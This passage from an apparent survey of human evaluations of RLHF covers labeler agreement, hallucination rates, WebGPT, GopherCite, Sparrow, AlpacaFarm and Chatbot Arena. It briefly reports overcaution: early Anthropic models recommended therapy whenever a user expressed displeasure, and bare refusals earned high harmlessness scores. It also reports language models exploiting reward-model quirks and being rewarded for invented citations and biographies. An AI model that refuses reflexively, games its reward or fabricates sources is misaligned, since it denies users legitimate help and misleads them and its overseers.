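The table also shows that ordinary RLHF lowered the largest model's score on SQuADv2 from 64.3 to 43.7 and its translation score from 38.9 to 24.2. The researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". They worried that developers would avoid a training method that made models worse at tasks people cared about.

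To fix this, the researchers kept training on some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. Each update then had two parts, one to raise the reward-model score and one to keep the model good at predicting ordinary text. The researchers call models trained this way InstructGPT, and labelers liked them about as much as the models trained without the extra text.

The remedy recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It did little for DROP, where the score stayed near 15, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Most of the loss on DROP had already happened during supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause.

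Some of the losses may reflect the form of the answers more than ability. With a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, at 69.9 against 69.8, and came close on DROP, at 33.3 against 35.3. Training also improved some scores. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, the largest model went from 56% to 67% with no examples in the prompt.

A stronger drift penalty did not work as well. When the researchers raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the drops in benchmark scores remained and the reward-model score fell sharply. Doubling the small model's training length also hurt, as its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

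## Whether raters outside the training group agreed

The labelers who scored InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests to check whether the model had only learned those labelers' preferences.

### New labelers and new predictions

Held-out labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. This was true for all three model sizes.

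The held-out labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers but took no screening test. OpenAI had picked its training labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, so their approval partly reflects the researchers' own tastes. The held-out labelers' approval doesn't have that problem, which makes them better judges in that respect, but they came from the same labor market and presumably worked from the same written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users, and prompts on which people disagree, still need study.

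The second test used reward models. The researchers split their training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9%. (An appendix to the paper attaches the two figures to the opposite groups, but the main text's version is more plausible, since a model should do better on people it has learned from.)

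Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models beat guessing by 22.4 points on labelers whose data they were trained on and by 19.6 points on new labelers. About seven eighths of the advantage over guessing carried over to new people. But all five groups belonged to the same screened team, so the test only covers differences between individuals on that team.

### Reading agreement against chance

Ouyang and colleagues also report how often two labelers made the same choice: 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time for training labelers and 77.3 ± 1.3% for held-out ones. Two people who choose between two outputs by tossing coins will agree 50% of the time, so the useful range runs from 50% to 100%. A common way to allow for this is

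agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (100% − chance agreement)

This gives 0.45 for the training labelers and 0.55 for the held-out ones, where 0 is coin-tossing and 1 is perfect agreement.

An agreement rate of 72.6% could arise in different ways. Perhaps 45% of the comparisons were obvious to everyone and labelers chose at random on the rest. Or perhaps every comparison had an answer that most people would choose, and each labeler chose it 84% of the time. Two such labelers would agree when both chose the common answer or both chose the other one, which is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73% of the time.

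In Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit post summaries, most disagreements between raters were probably mistakes, not random choices between equally good summaries. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. A single rater also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Taking a majority wouldn't have raised agreement if the disagreements came from random choices, but it would have raised it to about 78% if they came from mistakes. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, though some of them may have deferred to others.

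The unscreened held-out labelers agreed with each other more often than the screened training labelers did, by more than the margins of error. This doesn't show that they were better judges, because agreement depends heavily on what people are comparing. In the summarization study, it ranged from about 65%, for the weakest raters choosing between two summaries from the same RLHF model, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest pairs. InstructGPT's held-out labelers may have had easier pairs. The InstructGPT rates also cover only agreement within each group. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often a held-out labeler and a training labeler made the same choice on the same prompt.

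A high agreement rate can also mean very little if almost every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an AI assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments. Both said no so rarely that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Agreement beyond chance was therefore about zero, because they agreed on the ordinary cases but not on the exceptions. This matters for catching errors, which are rare in a good model's output.

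### Raters and the researchers who hired them

Agreement with researchers is a harder test for raters than agreement with each other, because researchers usually take more care and know what they wanted the model to learn. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time on one set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. These margins are one standard error, while the InstructGPT paper reports 95% confidence intervals, so the summarization figures are less precise than they look next to InstructGPT's.

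Anthropic found much lower agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they call poor. They had selected crowdworkers for writing quality rather than agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspect were an unrepresentative sample. On those comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. That makes sense if much of the disagreement was random error, since training on many people's choices averages such errors out.

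In the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters chose the best of four outputs, so chance agreement was 25%.

| Study | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labelers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters and researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
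| Bai and colleagues | Raters and researchers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | Raters | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Raters and researchers | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Raters | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| | Raters and researchers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |

On the happy continuations, raters agreed with researchers more often than with each other, as we would expect if raters differed from researchers only in making more mistakes. In a simple model where all mistakes are equally likely, the agreement beyond chance between the two groups is the geometric mean of the agreement beyond chance within each group. This predicts that raters and researchers would agree 47% of the time on continuations, close to the observed 44 ± 5%.

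For Reddit summaries, the same calculation predicts 52%, but the observed figure was 38 ± 5%, lower even than agreement among the raters. The raters' shared preference for copied sentences could explain that, but carelessness doesn't. New raters from the same company, working in the same way, would probably have agreed with the first set.

Some disagreement comes from asking people to weigh several things at once, because people who see the same faults in two answers can still disagree about which fault matters more. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone, 66.53% when they judged safety alone, and 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

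Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports agreement as Gwet's AC2 rather than as a percentage. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and counts close ratings as partial agreement. Three raters judged each comparison. For helpfulness, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, with lower values when the two models were about equally good. For safety, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 and averaged 0.92 on outputs from Meta's own chat model.

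The high agreement on safety also warrants some caution. Agreement was lower for models that often broke the safety rules and higher for those that rarely did. When nearly every output is harmless, raters can agree closely even if some of them would miss a harmful one.

### Experts, lay raters and other countries

More recent studies compare groups that differ more than two sets of contractors do. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of outputs from six models. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a verdict, and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were the easier pairs, so disagreement across the whole dataset may well be higher. The two experts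 disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, compared with about 67% expected if each had chosen evenly at random between the two outputs and a tie.

Yet the experts and the crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Their disagreements mostly canceled out in the averages, and the largest change in any model's win rate was 2.8 points. Jha warns that this stability depends on how far apart the models are. Any two models within about 4.3 points of each other have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the raters change. By the same estimate, a ranking of ten models has an 86% chance of changing somewhere.

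InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by a far larger margin than that, so a new group of labelers could disagree with the old one on many individual prompts and still prefer the same model overall. The result from held-out labelers is therefore good evidence about which model people prefer, but much weaker evidence that they prefer it for the same reasons or on the same prompts. This matters for training because a reward model learns from individual choices rather than from the final ranking.

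Lay raters can also all err in the same direction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathy in written conversations. Median agreement beyond chance was only 0.33, and the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. Random error would have put them higher on only about half, so the difference is systematic, although it is open to argument whether the experts are right about empathy. A second group of crowdworkers would probably be just as generous, so the two groups could agree well with each other while both differed from the experts.

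Most of InstructGPT's labelers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so they also had a culture partly in common. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the default answers of 21 language models were very similar in almost every language. A model can therefore satisfy a group of contractors and still leave out much of what other people want.

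A trained model may still keep its advantage abroad. *PLURAL* (2026) compared a model tuned on a global dataset of people's values with the untuned version in a blinded test. Raters in India chose the tuned model with a probability of 0.72 and those in Japan with a probability of 0.71. In Brazil the figure was 0.58, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had also planned to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough participants. The tuning was meant to suit different cultures, so the result is encouraging for that kind of training but doesn't show that a model trained on one country's raters would do equally well elsewhere.

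### When every rater misses the same error

All of these checks compare people with other people, so they can fail completely if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose two separate groups of raters compare pairs of answers to medical questions, with one answer in each pair from a model before RLHF and the other from the same model afterwards. Both groups could prefer the same answers and still miss dosing errors that a pharmacist would find by looking up every dose.

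| Type of pair | Number | Group 1 chooses | Group 2 chooses | Pharmacist chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later answer is better | 60 | Later | Later | Later |
| The earlier answer is plainly better | 20 | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |
| The later answer reads better but gives a wrong dose | 20 | Later | Later | Earlier |

Both groups give the later model a win rate of 80%, but the pharmacist puts it at 60%, and both groups chose the same 20 wrong doses. The result would still get the best possible score on every test in the InstructGPT study. The groups agree on every pair, so their agreement beyond chance is 1, and a reward model that had learned Group 1's choices exactly would predict Group 2's with 100% accuracy.

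Adding raters and taking a majority vote can make the verdict worse when most raters are likely to miss an error. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of missing a wrong dose, the majority of three raters will miss it about 90% of the time. Voting improves the verdict only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only answers that were helpful and honest, but found that they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The researchers had not expected crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, but they describe a dead link as probably among the easiest lies to expose. If raters in another group don't click on links either, they will reward the same made-up addresses.

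Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recognized a similar limit in a test of their reward models. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used the first to train the language model and the second to check it. As training went on, the second reward model began to give lower scores than the first, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of the first. But the researchers call the experiment inconclusive because the two reward models may share faults. For example, if the raters for both halves overlooked dead links, neither reward model would learn to penalize those links.

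High agreement among AI judges doesn't necessarily mean they are accurate. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time when choosing between answers, while AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The AI annotators may be more consistent because they are more accurate, or because they learned from similar data and have similar faults.

Held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT's outputs, so the model is unlikely to have merely overfitted to the labelers who trained it. But this comparison could not detect weaknesses in judgment that both groups shared, and they probably shared several, since both had the same instructions, limited time and no answer key.

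## Human-rated hallucination and factual accuracy before and after RLHF

People who agree about which answer is better may all be missing the same errors, so some studies also asked raters about facts. They asked for three kinds of judgment:

- whether an output adds information that is absent from the text the user supplied (closed-domain hallucination)
- whether a statement that the model makes from memory is false
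- whether a source that the model cites supports its claim

Raters need different evidence to catch different kinds of error. If a model adds something that isn't in the text it was given, raters can catch it by checking that text. If a model states a falsehood from memory, raters have to know the right answer or look it up. If a model cites a source, raters can compare the claim with the quoted passage, but the claim may still be false if the passage is wrong or out of context.

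### Additions to a supplied text

Some customer requests in the InstructGPT study included a text and asked for something based on it, such as a summary. For these tasks, labelers marked whether each output contained information that wasn't in the text. Ouyang and colleagues report a closed-domain hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. A true statement counts as a hallucination if it isn't in the text, so the rate measures faithfulness to the text more than truth.

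The post in which OpenAI announced the models also gives a rate for the SFT model. All three figures combine the three model sizes.

| Model | Outputs with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT model | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

The post gives InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 17.2%, while the paper gives 21%, and the post doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up at most about half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT model.

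OpenAI says that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3, while some commentators say the study shows that RLHF made hallucination worse. Both statements fit the table, because OpenAI is comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 and the commentators are comparing it with the SFT model. Supervised fine-tuning cut the base model's hallucination rate from 41% to about 7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 9 to 13 percentage points.

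The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT would have been useful to a customer choosing between them in 2022. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model is a better test of whether reinforcement learning itself made the model more faithful to a text, and in this study it did not. This test is imperfect because reinforcement learning started from a slightly different SFT model.

Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. Most customer requests were for open-ended writing, which gives the model no source text to depart from. Labelers also put helpfulness first when ranking outputs for training, so they may have welcomed additions like the invented quantities in InstructGPT's shopping list.

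Length may also have contributed. The SFT model imitated example answers that were often very short, and labelers gave each output a single yes or no, so a longer output had more chances to fail. If every claim independently had a 2.7% chance of going beyond the text, an output with three claims would contain at least one addition 7.9% of the time (1 − 0.973³), and an output with seven claims would do so 17.4% of the time. These are almost exactly the SFT and InstructGPT rates in the table, so the whole increase could have come from outputs with a little over twice as many claims, each as reliable as before. The published rates are per output, so they don't show whether that happened.

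The summarization studies also found no consistent effect on accuracy. Starting from an SFT model, RLHF left accuracy almost unchanged in the 2019 study and raised it in the 2020 study, where summaries were short and raters had to mark down even small unsupported details. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce such details when raters look for them and the output can't get much longer. InstructGPT's training met both conditions less well.

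### How longer answers gain truths and errors together

The same arithmetic applies to any kind of factual claim. Suppose that training triples the number of claims in a typical answer and also makes each claim slightly more reliable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 4 | 12 |
| Share of claims that are true | 95% | 97% |
| True claims per answer | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| False claims per answer | 0.20 | 0.36 |
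| Answers with at least one false claim | 19% | 31% |

(The last row assumes that errors are independent.)

Scoring individual claims would show that this model had become more accurate, while scoring whole answers would show that it hallucinated more. The later model is better for a reader who wants an overview of a subject, but it may be worse for someone who will act on every statement, such as a patient following instructions about a medicine. That reader also has three times as much to check.

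Short answers can score well on truthfulness by making few claims. A model that refuses every question makes no false claims, so a measure of truthfulness should be paired with a measure of how much the model tells the user.

### Falsehoods from memory

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning can cause hallucination. If a person writes an example answer using a fact that the model never learned, training on that answer effectively teaches the model to state things it has no basis for. Reinforcement learning could correct this by penalizing made-up claims. InstructGPT's closed-domain hallucination rates don't test this theory, because the prompts in those tasks supplied the facts.

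TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" It scores answers on whether they are true and whether they are informative, because "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. Using human ratings, Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models gave true and informative answers slightly but significantly more often than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

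TruthfulQA includes questions that its creators selected because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Excluding those questions reduced the gain by a couple of percentage points, but it remained significant.

Automatic scoring made the improvement look much larger. A model trained to grade TruthfulQA answers classified 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% of the largest InstructGPT's. For the smallest models, the share rose from 19% to 29%, although human raters had found a slight fall. In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

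By the same automatic measure, the largest SFT model scored only 27%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came with reinforcement learning. If human ratings followed that pattern, reinforcement learning would have made the model worse at sticking to a supplied text and better at avoiding popular myths. This inference is tentative because the size of the automatic scores is unreliable.

People can also find it hard to judge whether an answer is true. One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 wrote that eating socks lets you taste enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, gave several other theories, and added that no hard scientific evidence supports any of them. The disclaimer is correct, but the experts are presumably invented, and a reader might well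 take them more seriously than GPT-3's nonsense. A rater has to decide whether the disclaimer makes up for citing such experts.

However, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports a decline in an automatic test, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. After four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters were trained on Anthropic's human comparisons, their accuracy fell by an average of 25%, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop. Choosing from a list is a different task from writing an answer, so the result doesn't contradict the human ratings of InstructGPT. It is consistent with the small InstructGPT's poor results. The training data may be partly responsible for the drop, since Anthropic's crowdworkers had done little fact-checking.

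### WebGPT: answers with references

Checking claims that a model makes from memory is slow and often takes expertise, so OpenAI tried having the model supply its own evidence. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, collect quotations and write an answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

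The WebGPT researchers first trained models to imitate people using a browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They used the reward model in two ways. In one, they trained the imitation model further with reinforcement learning. In the other, they sampled up to 64 answers from the imitation model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, which involves no further training of the language model. Raters preferred the reinforcement learning model to the imitation model 58% of the time, and the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. WebGPT's main results use the best-of-64 method.

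In most of these comparisons, raters marked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The researchers considered independent research too difficult and subjective, so they didn't require it. In their final verdict, raters gave the most weight to whether an answer avoided unsupported information. By this standard, WebGPT was about as accurate as the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser.

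In one comparison, Nakano and colleagues did tell raters to check doubtful claims with a search engine. They hired new raters to compare WebGPT's answers, stripped of citations, with the highest-voted Reddit answers. These raters found WebGPT's answers more useful overall 69% of the time. The researchers put less weight on this result than on the comparison with their own demonstrators, partly because even someone with a search engine often lacks the expertise to judge an answer without references.

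"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" argues that WebGPT also hallucinated less than GPT-3, but it did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. It relied instead on earlier research showing that access to documents reduces made-up claims.

On TruthfulQA, human raters judged 75% of WebGPT's answers true and 54% both true and informative. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. However, the GPT-3 scores came from an automatic grader, which the researchers trusted for GPT-3's answers but not for WebGPT's, because their style was unfamiliar. WebGPT could also search the web while GPT-3 could not, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

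Nakano and colleagues also recognized that their method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3 answered that it had no comment, which scores as true but uninformative. They warned that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative, so users might rely on them too much, even though WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3.

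### GopherCite: supported but not always true

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter GopherCite. The model answered questions from Google search results and attached an exact quotation to each answer. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether the quotation supported it.

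The rating criteria came close to a test of truth. Raters were to mark an answer as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and as unsupported if they knew it was false. But a rater who didn't know the answer could judge only from the quotation and the document's title. The reward model also received only the quotation, without the rest of the page, so a passage that was misleading out of context could get a good rating from both.

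The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. In the best-of rows, each answer is the one with the highest reward-model score, so both columns already use human preferences. The first-answer rows better isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

| | SFT model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, first answer | 50.4% | 60.9% |
| Short factual questions, best of 64 | 80.0% | 74.8% |
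| Requests for explanation, first answer | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| Requests for explanation, best of 64 (SFT) or 16 (RLHF) | 57.9% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the rate for first answers by about 10 points on both kinds of question. The samples had only 115 and 121 questions, and each rate has a 90% margin of error of 7 to 8 points, so neither result is conclusive alone, though the two are consistent. On short questions, the advantage disappeared when the reward model was used to select from 64 answers.

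GopherCite could also use the reward model to determine when to answer "I don't know". Declining about 30% of the questions raised its rate above 90% on short questions and above 80% on explanations. Evaluations of systems that can decline therefore have to report how many questions the system attempted.

Menick and colleagues report that none of this made GopherCite more truthful on TruthfulQA, where its answers rarely counted as truthful when compared with the benchmark's correct answers. They explain that a quotation can support a claim even when the document is wrong or describes a fictional world. Raters' judgments of support improved by 10 points, and although the two tests used different questions, the lack of any gain on TruthfulQA is a clear reason not to treat "supported" as a synonym for "correct".

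### Sparrow: a separate check of the facts

DeepMind's Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model that could determine when to search, extended the method to conversation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained the model on raters' preferences and on their judgments of whether it had broken any of 23 rules. When an answer came with evidence, raters again judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

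Raters judged 78% of the RLHF model's answers with evidence plausible and supported when the reward models chose the best of eight answers. With the same selection, the SFT model reached 76% and the prompted model without fine-tuning reached 71%. The 2-point difference between the RLHF and SFT models is within the margin of error. Much of the gain again came from selection, since the prompted model that always searched reached 61% without it.

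Raters in Glaese and colleagues' study didn't have to judge whether an answer was correct or check it against outside sources, so the researchers ran a small separate study of correctness. Participants held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search, asking factual questions and follow-ups. Some of the researchers then looked up the claims in each reply, ignoring any evidence the model had provided, and rated the reply on a five-step scale from false to true.

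The researchers who built Sparrow rated 63% of its replies as fully true, compared with 44% for the prompted model, a difference too large to be due to chance. Including mostly true replies raised Sparrow's figure to around 80%. However, the researchers were grading their own system, and they would have been able to tell which model they were reading from the evidence Sparrow displayed. They also note that anyone looking for errors in Sparrow's answers can easily find them.

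The participants separately rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations and the prompted model in 54%, a difference of 15 points. The share of fully true replies rose by 19 points. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts replies, but it gives no sign that people's trust grew faster than the model's accuracy.

The fact-check doesn't show how much RLHF contributed, because Sparrow had web search and the prompted model did not. Fact-checking the SFT and RLHF models in the same way, both with search, would have shown RLHF's effect.

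## Evaluations published with chat models, 2022 to 2026

The evaluations that developers publish with new chat models often leave out the SFT model, as Sparrow's fact-check did. Developers want to show that a new model beats what customers already use, so they naturally compare it with their previous model or a competitor's. The two models then differ in their base models and training data as well as in RLHF. To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers have to compare a model with an earlier stage of its own training. Groups at Anthropic, Fudan University and Stanford published human comparisons of that kind in 2022 and 2023.

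### Comparisons between training stages

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two models at once. At each turn both models wrote a reply, and the worker picked the better one.

The "before" model had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it to behave as if every chat began with sample conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a technique called context distillation. Bai and colleagues liken this to simple prompting, so the model is closer to a prompted base model than to an SFT model. Reinforcement learning started from this exact model, whereas the SFT model in InstructGPT's main comparison was not the starting point for reinforcement learning.

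The researchers converted the workers' choices into Elo scores, which predict preferences by the same rule as reward-model scores, with about 174 Elo points to one reward-model point. A model that leads by 100 Elo points is expected to win 64% of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the distilled one, and their favorites were the models that Anthropic had retrained roughly every week on fresh comparisons. Those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test of the fresh comparisons' effect. They trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the earliest data and the other an even mixture that included comparisons of newer models' outputs. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

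The human scores improved during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this result.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, compared RLHF models directly with the SFT models they came from. They generated one answer per model for prompts that neither training stage had used, and asked annotators which they preferred. The models had 7 billion parameters. The results for English were:

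| Prompts | RLHF preferred | SFT preferred | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

If the remaining comparisons were ties, the RLHF model won about 93% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness. Annotators also preferred the RLHF model in Chinese.

The large gap on harmlessness may partly reflect how easy it is to score well on that test. The English reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A model that refuses more reliably can therefore win easily on dangerous prompts. The advantage was much smaller on ordinary requests, where a refusal would lose.

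Neither row measures accuracy. Zheng and colleagues examined their reward models' worst mistakes and found high scores for answers that sounded helpful but were false. In response to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai was, the reward model scored a long, invented biography significantly higher than a short, correct one.

### AlpacaFarm and the value of example answers

By 2023, some researchers doubted that reinforcement learning mattered much. OpenAI had revealed that text-davinci-003 (Davinci003 below) was its only instruction-following GPT-3 model trained with PPO, and the model before it already worked very well. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system for testing training methods cheaply with simulated raters, and checked it against human raters. They chose 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, and had them compare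 each model's answers to 805 instructions with Davinci003's.

| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 | 
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, the base model | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, then PPO | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, told to keep answers short | 52.9% |

The standard error is 1.7 points or slightly more for every model except LLaMA, so the improvement of almost 11 points from PPO is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters would choose the PPO model over its SFT starting point about 61% of the time, according to the formula that links scores to preferences. This estimate is indirect, and the same method overstated InstructGPT's win rates by about nine percentage points.

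On the same scale, supervised fine-tuning closes about 85% of the gap between LLaMA and the PPO model. InstructGPT had about 40% of its advantage over plain GPT-3 before reinforcement learning. The studies used different models, data and raters, so there is probably no single answer to how much of a chat model's appeal comes from RLHF.

The table also shows that training on five times as many example answers brought no improvement, while RLHF with 10,000 human comparisons, which cost about $3,000, brought a clear one. This suggests that a developer would do better to use RLHF than to buy more example answers, at least for this small model and this collection of examples.

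Much of the improvement may be due to length. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters and the PPO model's 637. (The paper labels the second figure as tokens, but no answer could exceed 300 tokens.) Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family. The PPO model wrote a numbered list with a sentence or so on each cause. Some readers would find that more useful, but Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred longer answers in general.

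Differences in answer length can substantially distort a ranking. A 7-billion-parameter PPO model apparently did slightly better than ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed to having asked ChatGPT for answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, and with an AI as the judge, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons with Davinci003 and the PPO model won 44%.

### Predecessors and rivals

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Raters saw one answer from each model, unlabeled and in random order, and judged which the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of 5,214 real user prompts. Because GPT-4 also had a much stronger base model, the figure doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

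OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions, which were scored with an answer key instead of by human raters. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on such exams therefore came mostly from the base model.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters tended to prefer GPT-3.5's conversational replies to those of the newer GPT-4o. The researchers examined 60 replies on which the scores differed and found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging.

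*Llama 2* charts the win rate of Meta's chat model against ChatGPT after successive rounds of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Automated judges, not people, produced these win rates, so the chart is not a human before-and-after study.

| What Meta compared with ChatGPT | Judge | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Successive training stages | Meta's reward models | Above 50% on helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version |
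| Successive training stages | GPT-4 | Above 60% for the latest version |
| The finished 70-billion-parameter model | People, three per prompt | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Meta acknowledges that its reward models may favour Llama 2-Chat, since it was trained to maximize their scores. GPT-4 was a more neutral judge, but it still rated the latest version clearly above ChatGPT, while people rated the finished model about equal to ChatGPT. GPT-4 and the human raters saw different sets of prompts, so their ratings aren't directly comparable. The human test used about 4,000 prompts, none about coding or reasoning.

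To check that a new version was no worse than the last, Meta had annotators compare answers from both while they produced the next batch of training data. But the human results it presents as its main evaluation compare its models with open models and other companies' models.

Two later reports also compare models with competitors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares Meta's largest model with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finds it within the margin of error of GPT-4 on nearly all capabilities. Meta withheld the test prompts from the teams that built the model to prevent overfitting. In *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), annotators compared Nvidia's model with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts and recorded 28% wins, 47% ties and 25% losses. Two reports from 2024 are not enough to show whether leading laboratories still publish human comparisons between training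 stages in 2026.

### Chatbot Arena

The largest human comparison of rival models is open to anyone. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, where visitors vote on models' answers:

1. A visitor types any prompt.
2. Two anonymous models answer side by side.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad".
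4. The site reveals the models' names.

The researchers also discard conversations that mention a model or company by name, since these could reveal which model is answering. By January 2024, they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 visitors.

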